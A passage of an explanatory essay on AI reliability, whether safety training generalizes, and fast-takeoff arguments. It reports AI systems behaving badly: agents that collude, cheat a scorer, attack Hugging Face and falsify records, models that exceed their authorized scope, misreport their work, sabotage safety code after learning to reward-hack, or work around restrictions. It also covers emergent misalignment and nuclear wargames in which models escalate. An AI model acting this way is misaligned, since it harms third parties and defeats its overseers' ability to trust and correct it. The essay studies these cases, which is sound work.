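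Mowshowitz is probably at least partly right about the cause, and Marcus is right that the high-reliability figures are poor. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with a power grid gains little from knowing that it always fails on a few kinds of task rather than failing at random, unless they know which kinds. Mowshowitz's condition about checking matters more, because a general can't test whether an order to fire is correct before giving it, the way a programmer can run code to see whether it works.

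Reliability on these tests is nevertheless improving quickly. When the best 50% horizon was about an hour, Epoch AI extended METR's curve in the same naive way and got a 99% horizon of less than a minute. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked for the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The best at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast was 3.4 hours. Mythos came close to that forecast before the survey ended. But METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when a model had to operate a computer by sight than when it wrote software, so none of these figures can be assumed to apply in a hospital ward or on a battlefield.

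### Accuracy up, consistency barely

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) set out to measure reliability, which METR didn't design its tasks to do. They borrowed their criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and asked whether an agent gives the same result each time, copes with small changes, can predict when it is likely to be wrong and avoids severe errors when it fails.

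The Princeton team tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using tasks from two benchmarks. They took 165 tasks from GAIA that involve browsing the web and handling files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent can issue refunds and change bookings. They used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the other 24 contained errors. They ran every task five times, rephrased the instructions, changed data formats and made some of the agent's tools fail.

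Their measure of consistency gives an agent that succeeds on a task with frequency p a score of (2p − 1)² for that task. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time and 0.36 if it succeeds 80% of the time. An agent that always fails therefore counts as perfectly consistent. The researchers intended this because they wanted to measure reliability separately from ability.

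Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents often solved a task on some attempts but not others. Rephrasing an instruction sometimes made them fail, although they handled tool failures well. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Recent models did get better at estimating their chance of being right, and they broke the airline's rules much less often. The most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

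The study used only two benchmarks, tried only one harness on each, and relied on another language model to judge safety violations. It also predates GPT-6 Astra and later models. Still, other tests have found a similar gap. In *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, an agent had occasional strong runs but beat the provided baseline on the main task in only 1 of 15.

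Rabanser and colleagues cite the aviation authorities' target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time, on any kind of task, is far less reliable than that. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of an agent's failures are harmless and an aircraft gets its safety from many components and procedures that back each other up. But these backups protect people only if they don't all fail for the same reason.

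### Would a second model catch the mistake?

An obvious safeguard is to have one model check another, preferably one from a different company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how independent such models are. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

On one leaderboard, with 71 models and over 14,000 questions, two models that both answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Guessing among the three wrong options would have produced 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs. As models become more accurate,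 they may therefore fail less often but in more similar ways.

Some of this agreement may be harmless. A wrong option can tempt anyone, and if the answer key is mistaken, two models that agree on the right answer will count as making the same error. But the agreement caused a practical problem when Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others. The grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their mistakes as correct whenever it would have made them too.

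They also simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model to rank applicants, around 20% got none. Some of those rejections are legitimate, because weak candidates should do badly everywhere. But the result still shows that having many separate decision-makers gives people little protection if they all rely on similar models.

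A second model will catch some errors, probably many. But it is least likely to catch the mistakes that capable models share, which are also the most likely to occur in many places at once.

### Two high-stakes cases: medicine and weapons

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for medical questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York published a test of it in *Nature Medicine*. Clinicians wrote 60 patient descriptions, and the researchers submitted each one to the service under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's background or a relative's opinion. The service gave 960 recommendations on how urgently the patient needed care.

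The system recommended too little urgency in 52% of the cases that doctors had classed as emergencies. It recognized strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, which can kill within a day or so, to see a doctor in the next 24 to 48 hours. If the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases were far more likely to change, mostly toward less urgent care.

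The patients were fictional, and a real one could answer follow-up questions or ignore the advice, so the test doesn't show how many people the service has harmed. It does show a failure that would be hard for users to guard against, because someone who sees the system do very well on a textbook stroke has no way of knowing that it is weaker on a less typical emergency. The service meets some of the conditions for catastrophe, since it has many users and little supervision, but it harms people one at a time, and each of them can still go to a hospital.

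Those limits might disappear with weapons. Earlier work had mostly theorized about how language models behave in a nuclear crisis. To get evidence, Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Across 21 games, the models could choose anything from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in about 95% of the games. No model ever gave in, however badly it was losing, although some reduced the level of violence.

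Payne stresses how sophisticated the models' reasoning was. They anticipated their opponents and used deception, so they weren't unreliable in the sense of bungling a task. The results are better evidence for Marcus's point about power, because a system can reason well and still have judgment that nobody should trust with a weapon. They are weaker evidence of what a model would do in a real crisis, since the game had no real casualties and a different scenario might have produced more restraint.

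No government is known to have given a language model control of nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use them. But experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, described in Payne's review of earlier research, suggest that a nuclear threat may be more credible when an automated system backs it, because automation reduces human control. If so, a government could have a strategic reason to give authority to a machine without believing that the machine is reliable.

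A dispute over conventional weapons became public in February 2026. The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, wanted to be able to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved. It objected to the surveillance on civil liberties grounds and to the weapons on grounds of reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that today's frontier systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power them. He offered to work with the department to improve the systems' reliability.

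The department replied that it did not want to use AI for weapons without human involvement, but that a private supplier couldn't dictate how the military lawfully uses a product. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department moved to label the company a supply-chain risk. The dispute went to court.

One can read this as reassuring, because a developer with a large contract at stake told its customer that the product wasn't good enough, and the customer said it didn't want the dangerous use anyway. But it can also be read as alarming, because the only firm barrier at issue was a contract clause, and the government punished the company that insisted on keeping it. Although the dispute doesn't show that anyone has deployed an unreliable autonomous weapon, it does show that a developer's warning may not determine how much authority a system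 gets.

### Slow adoption and resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who both worked on the Princeton study that measured these systems' unreliability, have also made the most developed case against expecting catastrophe from them. Their April 2025 essay, "AI as Normal Technology," compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world because people and organizations had to change too.

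They agree with Marcus that power is what makes a system dangerous, but they are more hopeful because people decide how much power to give a machine and can withhold it without first making the machine trustworthy. Engineers already know how to limit a program's permissions, monitor its behavior and build in fail-safes. Companies also have commercial reasons to use these methods, since accidents attract lawsuits and regulators. Cruise, for example, lost its permit to run driverless taxis in California after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, while Waymo, which had a better safety record, expanded.

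Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes do the most harm. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool sold by the medical software company Epic. It did well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers examined it in a hospital, it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Experiences like this make hospitals cautious. For harms that happen anyway, they recommend building society's ability to absorb failures and recover from them, through measures such as better cybersecurity and competent local institutions.

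Mistakes so far probably haven't added up to something worse because people could switch off or repair the faulty systems, and enough of the surrounding world still worked to help with the recovery. Knight Capital needed a rescue, but the stock market survived. Most of the computers that CrowdStrike disabled were working again within days. Coding assistants became popular despite their errors partly because programmers review the results, and Rabanser and colleagues argue that systems working without such review should have to meet higher standards.

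The record on slow adoption is more mixed. Hundreds of American hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis tool when the outside evaluation appeared. ChatGPT Health didn't need a hospital's approval, because patients could use it directly. A field's institutions can move slowly while its members, or the public, adopt a product in weeks. Rabanser and colleagues also list an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. In each case, someone had granted the access or published the advice before establishing that the system could be trusted.

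Military competition is an even harder case for the argument, because an army that fears falling behind may accept risks that a car company's lawyers would reject. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their account of how AI spreads may not apply to the military. Resilience also depends on some part of society being unaffected and having time to respond, and correlated failures and irreversible acts can prevent that.

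Unreliable systems have caused serious, documented harm, including deleted data, missed diagnoses and large financial losses, but no unreliable AI system has yet caused mass death or the collapse of a vital system. The claim that one could is inferred from conditions that people have observed separately, in different systems, some of which contained no AI. This inference is strongest for automated weapons and for infrastructure that runs on a few similar models, and weak for most everyday uses. Nobody has the data to estimate a trustworthy probability of such a catastrophe. But it could happen without any advance beyond today's models if people gave them more authority than their reliability justifies.

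## If language models generalize poorly, how far can their safety training be trusted?

Developers limit what a model can reach, and they also train it to refuse dangerous requests, tell the truth and stay within its instructions. But a model learns this restraint in much the same way as it learns its skills, so anyone who doubts that the skills generalize has a reason to doubt that the restraint does too.

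### From doubtful skills to doubtful safeguards

Step by step, the argument runs:

1. Language models learn patterns from examples, and those patterns often fail in situations unlike the examples.
2. Safety training is the same kind of learning.
3. A model's good conduct may therefore fail in situations unlike its safety training.
4. The situations in which a failure would be catastrophic are mostly of that kind, because developers can't rehearse them.

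In safety training, developers show a model examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning to make answers more likely if people or other models rate them highly. Developers don't write rules into the network. A company can put "don't help anyone build a weapon" in the instructions a model reads before each conversation, but the model's tendency to obey instructions is itself learned. If models generalize poorly, good behavior in familiar conditions is weak evidence about behavior in unfamiliar ones, though this doesn't show that the safeguards will fail.

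Marcus applied this reasoning to alignment at a conference in December 2025, where he said that "you can't really align" language models, according to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025). He said that they hallucinate even when told not to, and could potentially fail to follow "don't do harm to humans" in the same way. In *LLMs*, an essay from June 2025, he had already complained that Claude neither understands nor follows its instructions, and that capabilities and adoption were moving much faster than "wisdom and honesty."

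Marcus made this argument most explicitly in a post from the same month, *The best simple argument for Pausing AI?* He argued that a system that can't reliably follow the rules of chess has no hope of following Asimov's laws, the fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 struggled to follow the rules of chess even though it could explain them. Marcus concluded that companies should perhaps pause the use of such models in safety-critical work until the models follow rules far more reliably.

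One reader replied that if the problem is that models can't follow rules, that seems like a reason to develop them until they can. The same reader was more worried about a system that can follow rules but isn't motivated to follow ours. A model gains nothing by making an illegal chess move, so such a move is weak evidence of what the model will do when breaking a rule would help it finish a task.

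An essay in Scientific American goes further than Marcus. It compares a model that has learned to tell the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date, and then lie. Both fit every observation made before that date, so no test can tell them apart in time. The logic is sound, but it applies just as well to a trusted colleague. A worry about language models in particular needs a reason to think that their restraint is likely to fail while their abilities still work.

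### Why uneven generalization is the dangerous kind

Suppose that a model meets an unfamiliar situation in which it could do serious harm. Let a be the chance that its ability carries over to that situation, and r the chance that its restraint does. Competent harm requires the ability to work and the restraint to fail. If the two are independent, the chance of that is:

a · (1 − r)

| Ability carries over (a) | Restraint carries over (r) | Chance of competent harm |
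|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 9% |
| 90% | 50% | 45% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a uniformly weak model is less worrying. When a and r are equal, the result can never exceed 25%. If ability and restraint always fail together in a strange situation, the model can't do competent harm there, though it can still cause accidents. The danger grows when developers extend a model's abilities to new situations faster than its restraint.

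In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a simple video game, CoinRun. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved it elsewhere, the system dodged obstacles as skillfully as before but ran past the coin to the end. Its skill carried over, but the goal it had learned was not the one its trainers intended. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

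Language models may be prone to the same split because their training is lopsided. Alexander Wei and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that the text used to teach a model its abilities covers a far wider range than its safety training. A model may therefore understand requests in an obscure format without having learned to refuse harmful ones in that format. Feedback is lopsided too, because a program that doesn't work produces an error the model can correct, but a model that exceeds its permissions often gets no error.

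Beren Millidge argued the reverse in a 2024 essay. He reasoned that judging an action is usually easier than carrying it out, and that a model trained on a vast amount of human writing understands well what people value, so it should recognize wrongdoing even in areas where it has little skill. This is plausible, and much of the evidence below supports it, but a model can recognize that an act is wrong and still do it.

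### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues published an experiment that complicates the skeptic's first premise. They further trained GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with an undisclosed security flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

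The retrained model gave misaligned answers to selected questions about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The rate was about 6% on a broader set of questions. The effect was much weaker in an open model from the Qwen family. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

The best clue to what the model had learned comes from a control experiment in which the users in the examples explained that they needed insecure code for a class on computer security. Training on the same code then did not produce the broad change. The difference was that the examples now implied an assistant helping a teacher rather than harming an unsuspecting user.

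Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues got a stronger effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and nearly all the answers were coherent, so the models had not simply broken down. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

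The bad behavior spreads unevenly, however. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether different training schedules could make a model behave better elsewhere while it learned the narrow task equally well, and found no strong case of this. They also found that a model's internal activity before the harmful training could help predict which questions it would later answer badly. This suggests that earlier training shapes where the damage spreads, but it doesn't give developers a way to prevent it.

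People disagree about whether these results are bad news. The pessimistic reading is that a small fault in the training data can spoil a model's conduct in situations nobody thought to check. Others think the model has a general notion of good and bad conduct, so good training should spread as widely as bad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, though deeply pessimistic about AI, called Betley's result possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good qualities were becoming linked inside the model. A few months later, researchers at OpenAI supported the optimistic reading when they found that a few hundred examples of good behavior could restore a model that had gone wrong in this way.

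An Anthropic experiment from November 2025 supports both readings. Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues told a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training, based on chat conversations, made it behave well in chats but not when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely prevented the wider misconduct, much as the computer security class did in Betley's experiment.

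Chat-based training failed to carry over to agents, as the skeptic would predict. The rest of the evidence is harder to reconcile with the idea that language models learn only narrow patterns, since training on code changed their answers about politics. These models generalize a good deal, but not always in the way or to the extent that their developers intend.

### Hugging Face and GPT-6.1 Astra

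In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. Each agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof, but an error in the benchmark made some of the tasks impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate and began working together on ways to cheat. Around 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to learn how the test was scored.

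The agents were highly competent in some respects. They divided the work, shared tools and reached milestones that METR thinks a single agent probably couldn't have reached. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

The whole effort was also a blunder. Within hours, the agents had worked out the data they needed to submit, but they did most of the later work because they mistakenly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked a real company to get around this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

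According to METR, the agents recognized that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group's cheating and were inclined to help their peers. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. This looks like misdirected competence, though the choice of target showed a good deal of incompetence. Marcus was right that a model may be able to state a rule and still break it, but these agents broke the rule for a purpose.

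The people running the test made mistakes too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the models ran with reduced safeguards and that the main one was an internal research model, not a product. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, most of which never used the message board, but METR studied only those that did, so nobody can calculate how many would have refused. Greenblatt (2026), who took part in the investigation and summarized it under the same title, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. At least 96 had falsified parts of their own records, but the falsifications the investigators saw were small tests, and the agents were interested in fooling the automated scorer.

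It is also not clear that the agents generalized poorly. OpenAI has said that agents had been using unauthorized message boards during training since May. If training rewarded them for cheating, they may have generalized that bad lesson very well to a new situation. METR's investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

The evidence on GPT-6.1 Astra is thinner. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it in September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorized scope and telling users what work it had done. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become less "lazy", meaning less likely to stop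 before finishing a task. It would continue without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

Customers want persistence, and this model seems to have become more persistent but less restrained. That pattern fits the dangerous combination better than it fits plain incompetence. The inaccurate reports are more ambiguous. A model may misdescribe its work because it is confused or because training rewarded it for appearing successful. OpenAI didn't know the cause and planned to investigate. The tests still had some value, since OpenAI noticed the problem and kept the model from the public.

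Safety findings for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, depended heavily on the test. In its safety overview, OpenAI described Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. But when the UK's AI Security Institute tested both models in simulated hacking exercises, Astra completed an unauthorized attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, as Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports. Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway because it seemed harmless or because nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

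The institute ran the exercise with OpenAI's standard safeguards switched off, and Astra may have behaved differently because it could tell the exercise was simulated. Part of the increase could also come from greater skill, since a weaker model might attempt an attack and fail to complete it. Still, a model can score better on its developer's own measures of restraint and behave worse in a setting those measures don't cover.

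Anthropic also had incidents during cybersecurity tests. Zvi recounts in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company sent Congress a letter calling them "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" rather than as evidence of misaligned goals, and later walked the letter back. Although a misconfigured test can explain how a model reached a real system, it can't by itself explain why the model kept going.

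### Evidence that the training works

Most people who use these models never see anything like this. Developers' broader tests usually find cooperative behavior. For example, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.5 as a "broadly well-aligned model" with low rates of undesirable behavior. The lapses are often mild, too. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website or worked around a restriction to reach paywalled data. The company judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than its earlier incidents.

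Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low." The rating had been "very low" until that summer. The card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published three weeks earlier, attributes the change to Anthropic's increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents. The rating was still "low" for Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi tentatively agreed with that rating, though he disputes other parts of the assessment.

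Anthropic does not base its low risk rating on safety training alone. In its *Risk Report* (2026), it first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning that they would struggle to do serious harm unnoticed. It also relies on monitoring and other barriers. These are good reasons to expect no catastrophe from present models, but the first gets weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic also argues from its experience with earlier models, but lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar point about an earlier model in *Claude Opus 4.8*, writing that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster.

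More direct evidence that developers can train good conduct comes from an August 2026 study by Anthropic. The company set Claude to work as an automated researcher on ten alignment failures, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each one, Claude searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model and tested the result. Anthropic measured success by how much of the distance to a perfect score each method covered:

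gap closed = (score after − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

Raising a score from 60 to 94 out of 100, for example, closes 85% of the gap to 100. Claude closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, without lowering the general abilities that Anthropic measured. The best methods also worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen during its research, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These results would be surprising if safety training taught only the patterns in its examples.

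In a more realistic trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Within 60 hours, Sonnet 5 found a method that closed 65% of the gap with just over 2,000 training examples. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through the full alignment training, closed 72%.

The unseen tests still measured the same ten failures, so they mostly posed new questions rather than new kinds of situations. Anthropic also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, the kind of training that taught MacDiarmid's model to cheat. The researcher, Claude, also needed watching, since a monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 records of its work, or 2.4%.

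### What would tell the two views apart?

A pessimist can argue that models learn restraint less thoroughly than they learn skills, and that this restraint will fail as they meet new situations. An optimist can argue that safety training teaches good behavior that carries over to most situations, and that the 2026 incidents had specific causes, such as impossible tasks or training that rewarded cheating. Models that usually behave well and occasionally do something alarming are consistent with both views, so we can't tell which is right by counting incidents.

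Researchers could instead measure ability and restraint on the same series of tasks, each less like the training than the one before. If restraint declines sooner than ability, the pessimist is right, but if they decline together or restraint lasts longer, the optimist has the better case. The tasks would have to be realistic enough that the models couldn't recognize them as tests, or good scores might only show that a model behaves well when it detects a test. Retesting Anthropic's repaired models after long training on unrelated work would also help, because restraint that survives such training is more than a surface habit.

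Experiments could also test what caused the July attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to reproduce the behavior in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases of it. In a more thorough investigation, they would remove parts of the data and see how the behavior changes. If a model trained without rewarded cheating also stopped breaking rules in unrelated settings, the problem would lie in what the model was taught, and developers could correct that. If it still broke rules whenever the situation was new, better training of the same kind would provide little reassurance, and Marcus's case for a different architecture with explicit rules would be stronger. METR couldn't run even the simplest of these experiments in August because it had no access to the main model involved in the attack.

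## Would a more data-efficient method bring a sudden jump in capability?

Skeptics of scaling often complain that language models need far too much data. Chollet and Byrnes both count efficient learning among the main things these models lack. This complaint implies that a much better way of learning exists, since people use one. If researchers found it, they could immediately run it on the chips that companies have bought for language models, and AI might go from unimpressive to superhuman before anyone had time to adjust.

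### How much less data do people need?

Estimates of how many words children hear usually rely on a 2017 study in which Jill Gilkerson and colleagues recorded what young children heard at home. Based on that study, *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives a range of 2 to 7 million words a year, and *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) puts the total by age 13 at under 100 million. The psychologist Michael Frank extended the estimate to adulthood in a chart whose code he published in 2024. His lower bound assumes 100,000 words a month, and his upper bound a million a month plus another 250,000 a week after the age of five. On those assumptions, a 20-year-old has encountered between 24 million and 435 million words.

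Alibaba's Qwen3 trained on about 36 trillion tokens (word fragments), according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a June 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong. That is roughly 27 trillion words, or between 60,000 and 1.1 million times as many as a 20-year-old has encountered. Frank's *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023) put the difference at 10,000 to 100,000 times.

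BabyLM is a competition to train the best language model on a childlike amount of text, either 100 million or 10 million words. The best entries have not matched children. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* points out that they could not produce or understand basic questions, which children can do by the age of two. The rules were also lenient, because they limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could train on it. Entries that used more computation tended to score higher.

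### Does the gap reveal a missing algorithm?

*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* attributes most of the gap to unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how the world works, while a network often starts with no knowledge. The essay cites a 2018 experiment in which Rachit Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game, so that players couldn't tell a ladder from an enemy. Players took over 20 minutes to finish the disguised version, compared with under two minutes for the original.

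Children also see things while they hear about them. By the essay's estimate, a child's eyes have sent the brain about 300 terabytes of data by age 12, while the training text for the largest openly documented models is about 80 terabytes. Byrnes replied in the comments that people born blind, or even deaf and blind, are about as capable as anyone else except at tasks that need the missing sense. So abundant sensory data is unlikely to be the main explanation.

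Another possible explanation is size. The brain has around 150 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons, and larger networks generally need less data to reach a given loss. A formula that Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues fitted in 2024 gives a rough idea of how far this goes. For a network with N adjustable numbers, or parameters, trained on D tokens, the loss is about:

L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2085 / D^0.366

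The last term is about 2.5 with 100 million tokens, however large the network is, and about 0.02 with 36 trillion. If the formula holds for so little text, a network of any size that learned the way language models do, but from only as many words as a child gets, would predict text far worse than today's models. Size alone can't explain the gap, so the brain must learn more from each word, or learn a great deal from everything else it experiences.

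Some existing methods learn more from each experience. EfficientZero V2 learns how a game works, then plans by simulating the results of its moves. After the equivalent of two hours of play on each of 26 Atari games, its average score was above the human baseline, although it beat people on only 15 of the games. It needs so little play because it does more computation, both to simulate moves and to review past ones. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* concludes that most ways of closing the gap would require more computation.

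If that is right, a data-efficient successor could not be built until more chips were available, and would probably arrive gradually. Byrnes, however, thinks the brain's method uses both data and computation efficiently. He points out that nobody can take a general learning algorithm, give it the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, and then teach it to drive in 30 hours. The essay's author answered that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2, with about two years of varied driving experience, would have perhaps a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a person, though nobody has tried it.

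Other skeptics draw a calmer conclusion from the same gap. Yarrow Bouchard, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes it as a sign that AGI isn't near, because nobody knows how to close the gap. Byrnes sees no contradiction with his own view, since a missing algorithm is a reason to expect AGI to take longer but also makes a jump more likely once someone finds it.

### Byrnes's argument for a sudden takeoff

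Takeoff is the transition from AI of modest importance to superintelligence. "Foom" is slang for a very fast takeoff, and Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) makes the most detailed recent case for expecting one.

He describes the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, as a mostly uniform learning algorithm that starts from random settings and consists of about 100 million repeating units. Nobody knows how it works, yet the same design has let people invent farming, science and rockets, which have no obvious connection to the tasks their ancestors faced on the savannah. For readers who doubt that the cortex is so uniform, he adds that the instructions for the whole brain have to fit into a fairly small genome. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack and researchers could discover.

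The cortex proves that such an algorithm is possible, but not that people can find it soon or that it would need little computation on ordinary chips. Byrnes nevertheless guesses that AGI as capable and as fast as a person could run on about one consumer gaming GPU. He thinks the same chip could train it from scratch, with a thousandth of the computation that went into the leading language models of 2022. He bases this mainly on his views of what the brain computes, and only partly on how little data people need.

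He next claims that getting from a seemingly irrelevant version of this AI to superintelligence would take very little research. He suggests 0 to 30 person-years, compared with the millions he attributes to *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. The difference comes from how he thinks the two kinds of AI learn.

Language models get most of their ability from imitation learning, which means learning by predicting or copying what people wrote or did. This makes them useful early, because they can repeat what people already know before they can work it out themselves. Byrnes thinks it also gives them a natural ceiling near existing human knowledge. The high mathematics scores of 2026 are some evidence against a low ceiling, though FrontierMath's problems had known answers.

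An AI that learned as the brain does would have to build its understanding from the ground up. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. He also points to deaf children in Nicaragua who created a grammatical language without having one to copy. An AI that learns this way would be unimpressive for a long time, especially next to language models. But he sees no reason for it to stop once it can work out for itself what people know. He argues that anything that could keep it from superintelligence would already have kept it from doing impressive intellectual work.

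The jump from obscurity to superintelligence would then take between zero and two years. At the low end, a single training run might make the whole jump within a week. Developers could raise the system's ability without a new discovery by giving it more neurons, running it faster or copying it.

Many accounts of fast takeoff depend on AI improving its own design. Byrnes's doesn't, and he explains the difference with a relation from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

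rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the quality-weighted effort that goes into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Fifteen researchers can finish 30 person-years of remaining work in two years. Finishing 3 million person-years of work in the same time would take the equivalent of 1.5 million researchers, so AI would probably have to do most of the research. Proponents of a fast takeoff from language models expect huge optimization power to overcome high recalcitrance. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be so low that a small group of people would be enough, and self-improvement would only shorten an already short period.

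A takeoff like this would leave almost no time to learn from weaker versions. Byrnes doubts that anyone would release the new AI before it became superintelligent, because its developers could achieve more by improving it than by selling it. He thinks safety researchers would therefore have to prepare while the method still looked like a minor research topic.

### How large is the hardware overhang?

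A hardware overhang is a stock of existing chips large enough for a newly found algorithm to run at great scale at once. Its size depends on how much computation the brain does. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, given the right software. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Thirty years is about 9.5×10^8 seconds, so at that speed:

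10^15 FLOP per second × 9.5×10^8 seconds ≈ 10^24 FLOP

Companies already appear to use far more computation to train one model than a brain uses in 30 years. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2×10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 20 times the brain's total, and that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which is 500 times the brain's total.

In January 2026 Epoch estimated that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, and found that the total was doubling about every seven months. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second at its peak. Together, these chips could match the computation of 15 million brains at once, or do 30 years' worth of one brain's computation in about a minute. The first comparison is more useful, because no developer could train a model in the second way. Nobody controls all the chips, and much learning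 has to happen in sequence.

But the brain's speed is very uncertain. Carlsmith considered figures from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second, and thought it less than 10% likely that matching the brain would take more than 10^21. The table shows how much this uncertainty matters.

| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP per second) | Computation in 30 years (FLOP) | GPT-4's training, in 30-year lifetimes | Brains that 15 million H100s could match |
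|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 2,000 | 1.5 billion |
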